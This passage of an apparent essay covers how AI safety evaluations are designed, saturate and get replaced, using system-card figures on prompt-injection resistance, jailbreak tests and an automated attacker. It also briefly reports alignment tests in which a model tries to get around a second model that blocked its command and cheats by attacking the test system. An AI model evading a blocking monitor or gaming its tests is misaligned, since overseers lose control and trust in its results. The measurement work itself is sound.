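| Fixed set | Falls as requests change, even with new weights | High if the grader and settings stay the same | Low | Grows with age |
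| Rolling sample of traffic | High for common requests, low for rare failures | Low unless old models are rerun | High | Low if the developer keeps the sample out of training |
| Fixed core with a rotating part | Depends on the size of the rotating part | High for the core | Medium | Mostly limited to the core |
| Simulated users | High for long conversations, but the designer chooses the request mix | Low if the simulator changes | High | Low unless the developer trains against the simulator |

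Fixed prompts alone don't make results comparable. In March, OpenAI reported a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.4 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. In its July card, OpenAI reported 55.7% on the same test, before adjusting for answer length. The average answer had shrunk from 3,311 characters to 2,275. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of its older models, so the model or its settings had probably changed under the same name.

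A rolling sample, such as the one in OpenAI's deployment simulation, tracks changes in both the share of each kind of request and the content of the requests. OpenAI takes these conversations from users who let it train on their data, so the same conversations could end up in training unless OpenAI sets them aside.

Combining a core with a rotating part lets evaluators check for leakage. Suppose a new model fails on 20% of the core attacks and 35% of the latest ones. If the previous model failed on 34% and 50%, the latest attacks are harder and the new model does better on both sets. If the previous model failed on 34% and 36%, almost all of the improvement is on the core, and leakage is a likely reason.

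Simulated users can reveal failures that develop over a long conversation, which a replay of one reply may miss. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user reacts to each reply, and the score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy, not the share of conversations without a violation. If 2% of messages break a policy independently of one another, a conversation with 20 replies has a 33% chance of containing at least one violation. OpenAI also made the simulated users adversarial and states that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

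For most developers, the best choice seems to be a test mix with a fixed core and a rotating part, weighted using a separate traffic sample. Tests with simulated users can supplement this mix, but the failure rates they produce shouldn't go into R unless the developer has checked that real conversations develop in a similar way.

### Replacing a test that has become too easy

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer show which is better. On 5,000 prompts, failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% are five and ten failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI called its standard set of disallowed requests relatively saturated and planned to stop publishing it. In its 2026 cards, it uses harder tests instead and continues to change them.

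| System card | Earlier test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | Jailbreak test based on StrongReject, a benchmark | Replaced with jailbreaks that take several turns |
| GPT-5.6, July | Separate tests for hate and harassment | Merged into one |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Two tests of known prompt injections | Dropped in favour of attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the assistant reads, such as an email. OpenAI reports that on its test of injections through connected services, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. But OpenAI had disclosed in March that its prompt-injection tests were splits of the data it used for training, so they didn't measure resistance to new attacks. The tests might have taken much longer to saturate if OpenAI had written new attacks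 for each model.

Their replacement was GPT-Red, whose results OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. One month later, OpenAI reported in the Astra card that Astra resisted 99.99% of GPT-Red's attempts to override higher-priority instructions, and called this test saturated too. Outside attacks were still succeeding. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work against Astra was 8.5%.

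Replacing a test can also exaggerate progress, because developers often build the new one from prompts that defeated older models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of one fixed set of biological jailbreaks in the Astra card, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had used attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. A fairer comparison would include as many attacks designed to defeat Astra as attacks designed to defeat the earlier models.

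However, leakage can't explain much of Astra's score. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. To reach 97.3% overall, Astra must have refused at least 94.6% of that half, even if it refused every prompt in the other half.

Anthropic has kept a more stable set of tests. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 lists one evaluation of harmful requests and one of benign requests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, still reports results of both kinds. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, and with a standard set of tests, Anthropic could trace the decline mainly to requests about illegal substances.

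The prompts behind these evaluations have changed, though. *Section 8*, a page of unofficial notes on the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several revisions. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated disordered eating from self-harm, and merged two child-safety categories. It reported that Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the gap came from the new category, in which Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

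This gap depends on how the test weights its categories. If a difference of over 20 percentage points in one category lowers the total by 1.4 points, that category makes up at most about 7% of the score. If such requests were 0.05% of deployment traffic, a 20-point difference would add 10 failures per 100,000 total requests.

Evaluators can sometimes add harder prompts without abandoning the old set. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic added experimental, higher-difficulty requests alongside its standard evaluations, which preserves the comparison with older models while the new prompts are being tested. But the difficulty of a set depends on the model. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview did better on the harder prompts (99.14%) than on the standard ones, perhaps because the two sets cover different categories.

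### Joining the old results to the new ones

To connect two tests, an analyst runs both on the same version of a model, with the same grader and settings. If the model's failure rate is *A* on the old test and *B* on the new one, an older result converts to the new scale as

converted result = old result × B / A

Suppose the current model has 58.8 failures per 100,000 on the old test and 83.8 on a new one that includes email tasks. The conversion factor is 1.43, so a previous model's rate of 70 on the old test would convert to about 100.

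Converting old rates with a single factor assumes that the new test raises every model's rate by the same proportion, which may be false. If both models handle email equally badly, the email tasks add 25 failures to each, and the previous model's rate should be 95. If the previous model had no access to email, it has no equivalent of the new figure. A better method is to convert each existing group separately and start a new series for email tasks. Running two or three old models on both tests shows whether a single factor is good enough.

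OpenAI's updated alignment tests show how much the factor can vary. One test measures how often a model tries to get around a second model that has blocked its command. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs in the original version and 7.3% in the version added on 22 September, a factor of 1.46. On another test, in which the model can cheat by attacking part of the test system, Sol's rate rose from 55.4% to 59.6%, a factor of 1.08. The factor from one test would therefore not work for the other. Astra's rate was zero in both versions of both tests, so no factor can be calculated for it.

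When rerun on the updated test, Sol tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs, compared with 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. Without the rerun, Luna's rate would have looked similar to Sol's original 5%. Some of Sol's increase could be due to chance or a change in the model version rather than to the updated test.

A conversion factor is imprecise when failures are rare. If the two tests produce *a* and *b* failures in independent samples, the standard error of the factor's logarithm is about √(1/a + 1/b). With 59 failures on the old test and 84 on the new one, the factor could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.0. Error accumulates with each conversion, so after four equally imprecise ones, a result could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.9. Using many of the same prompts in both tests reduces this error.

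Calculating a combined rate for two categories requires the grades for each output. In the March table for representative prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking had 46.6 harassment violations and 20.1 hate violations per 100,000 outputs. The combined rate could be anywhere from 46.6 to 66.7, depending on how many outputs violated both policies. An analyst who has kept the individual grades can calculate the exact rate without rerunning the model.

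The US consumer price index, which weights price changes by what households spend, offers a precedent for regular updates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it updated these weights every 10 to 15 years in the index's first half-century, then every two years from 2002 and every year from January 2023. Under the two-year schedule, the spending data were 36 months old on average. The bureau's *2023 CPI Weight Information* describes the first yearly update, which used 2021 spending, so the data were about 24 months old on average during 2023.

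When a price index gets new weights, they determine how it moves from its latest level, so the change of weights causes no jump. This suits a price index because people use it mainly to measure changes. The level of a safety rate also has to be right, because someone may use it to estimate how many people will receive an unsafe reply. A developer should therefore publish the rate under both the old and new weights at the point of change, even when a converted series looks smoother.

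### A worked report entry

This invented entry covers the three-group example. It lists the contribution from attacks on a separate line because a new defence can make that part out of date before the rest.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 4.2, default settings, with the usual safeguards |
| Sampling window | 1 to 28 September 2026, chat product only |
| Weights | Ordinary 98%, sensitive 1.9%, attacks 0.1% |
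| Test prompts from the same window | 80,000 ordinary, 16,000 sensitive, 4,000 attacks |
| Unsafe replies | 8 ordinary, 160 sensitive, 1,200 attacks |
| R | 58.8 per 100,000 requests |
| Contribution from attacks | 30.0 of the 58.8 |
| 95% range from sampling error in failure rates | 51 to 66 |
| R over plausible mixes | 48 to 94 |
| Requests that fit no group | 0.2% of traffic, with 2 unsafe replies among 200 graded |
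| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if a condition below is met |

The range over plausible mixes comes from recalculating R with September's failure rates and the traffic mix of each four-week period since January. R is lowest, at 48, for the period when sensitive requests made up 1.7% of traffic and attacks 0.07%, and highest, at 94, for the period when they made up 2.4% and 0.2%. Using mixes from actual periods avoids combining the highest shares of different groups when those shares never occurred together.

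Neither range includes the requests that fit no group. At 95% confidence, the failure rate for these requests is below 3.6%, so they could add as many as 7 failures per 100,000. Both ranges also depend on the grader being right and the content of each group staying the same.

The entry expires early under any of these conditions:

- R, recalculated with the latest four weeks of shares and September's failure rates, falls outside 48 to 94.
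- More than 0.5% of requests fit no group.
- A monthly sample of graded replies shows that a group's failure rate has changed significantly.
- The developer changes the model, its safeguards or the grader, or launches a feature that brings new kinds of request.

After the entry expires, it is still a valid record of September. The developer can reuse some of the 100,000 prompts as the core of the next test if it has kept them out of training. It can also run version 4.2 on the new prompts to connect the two results.
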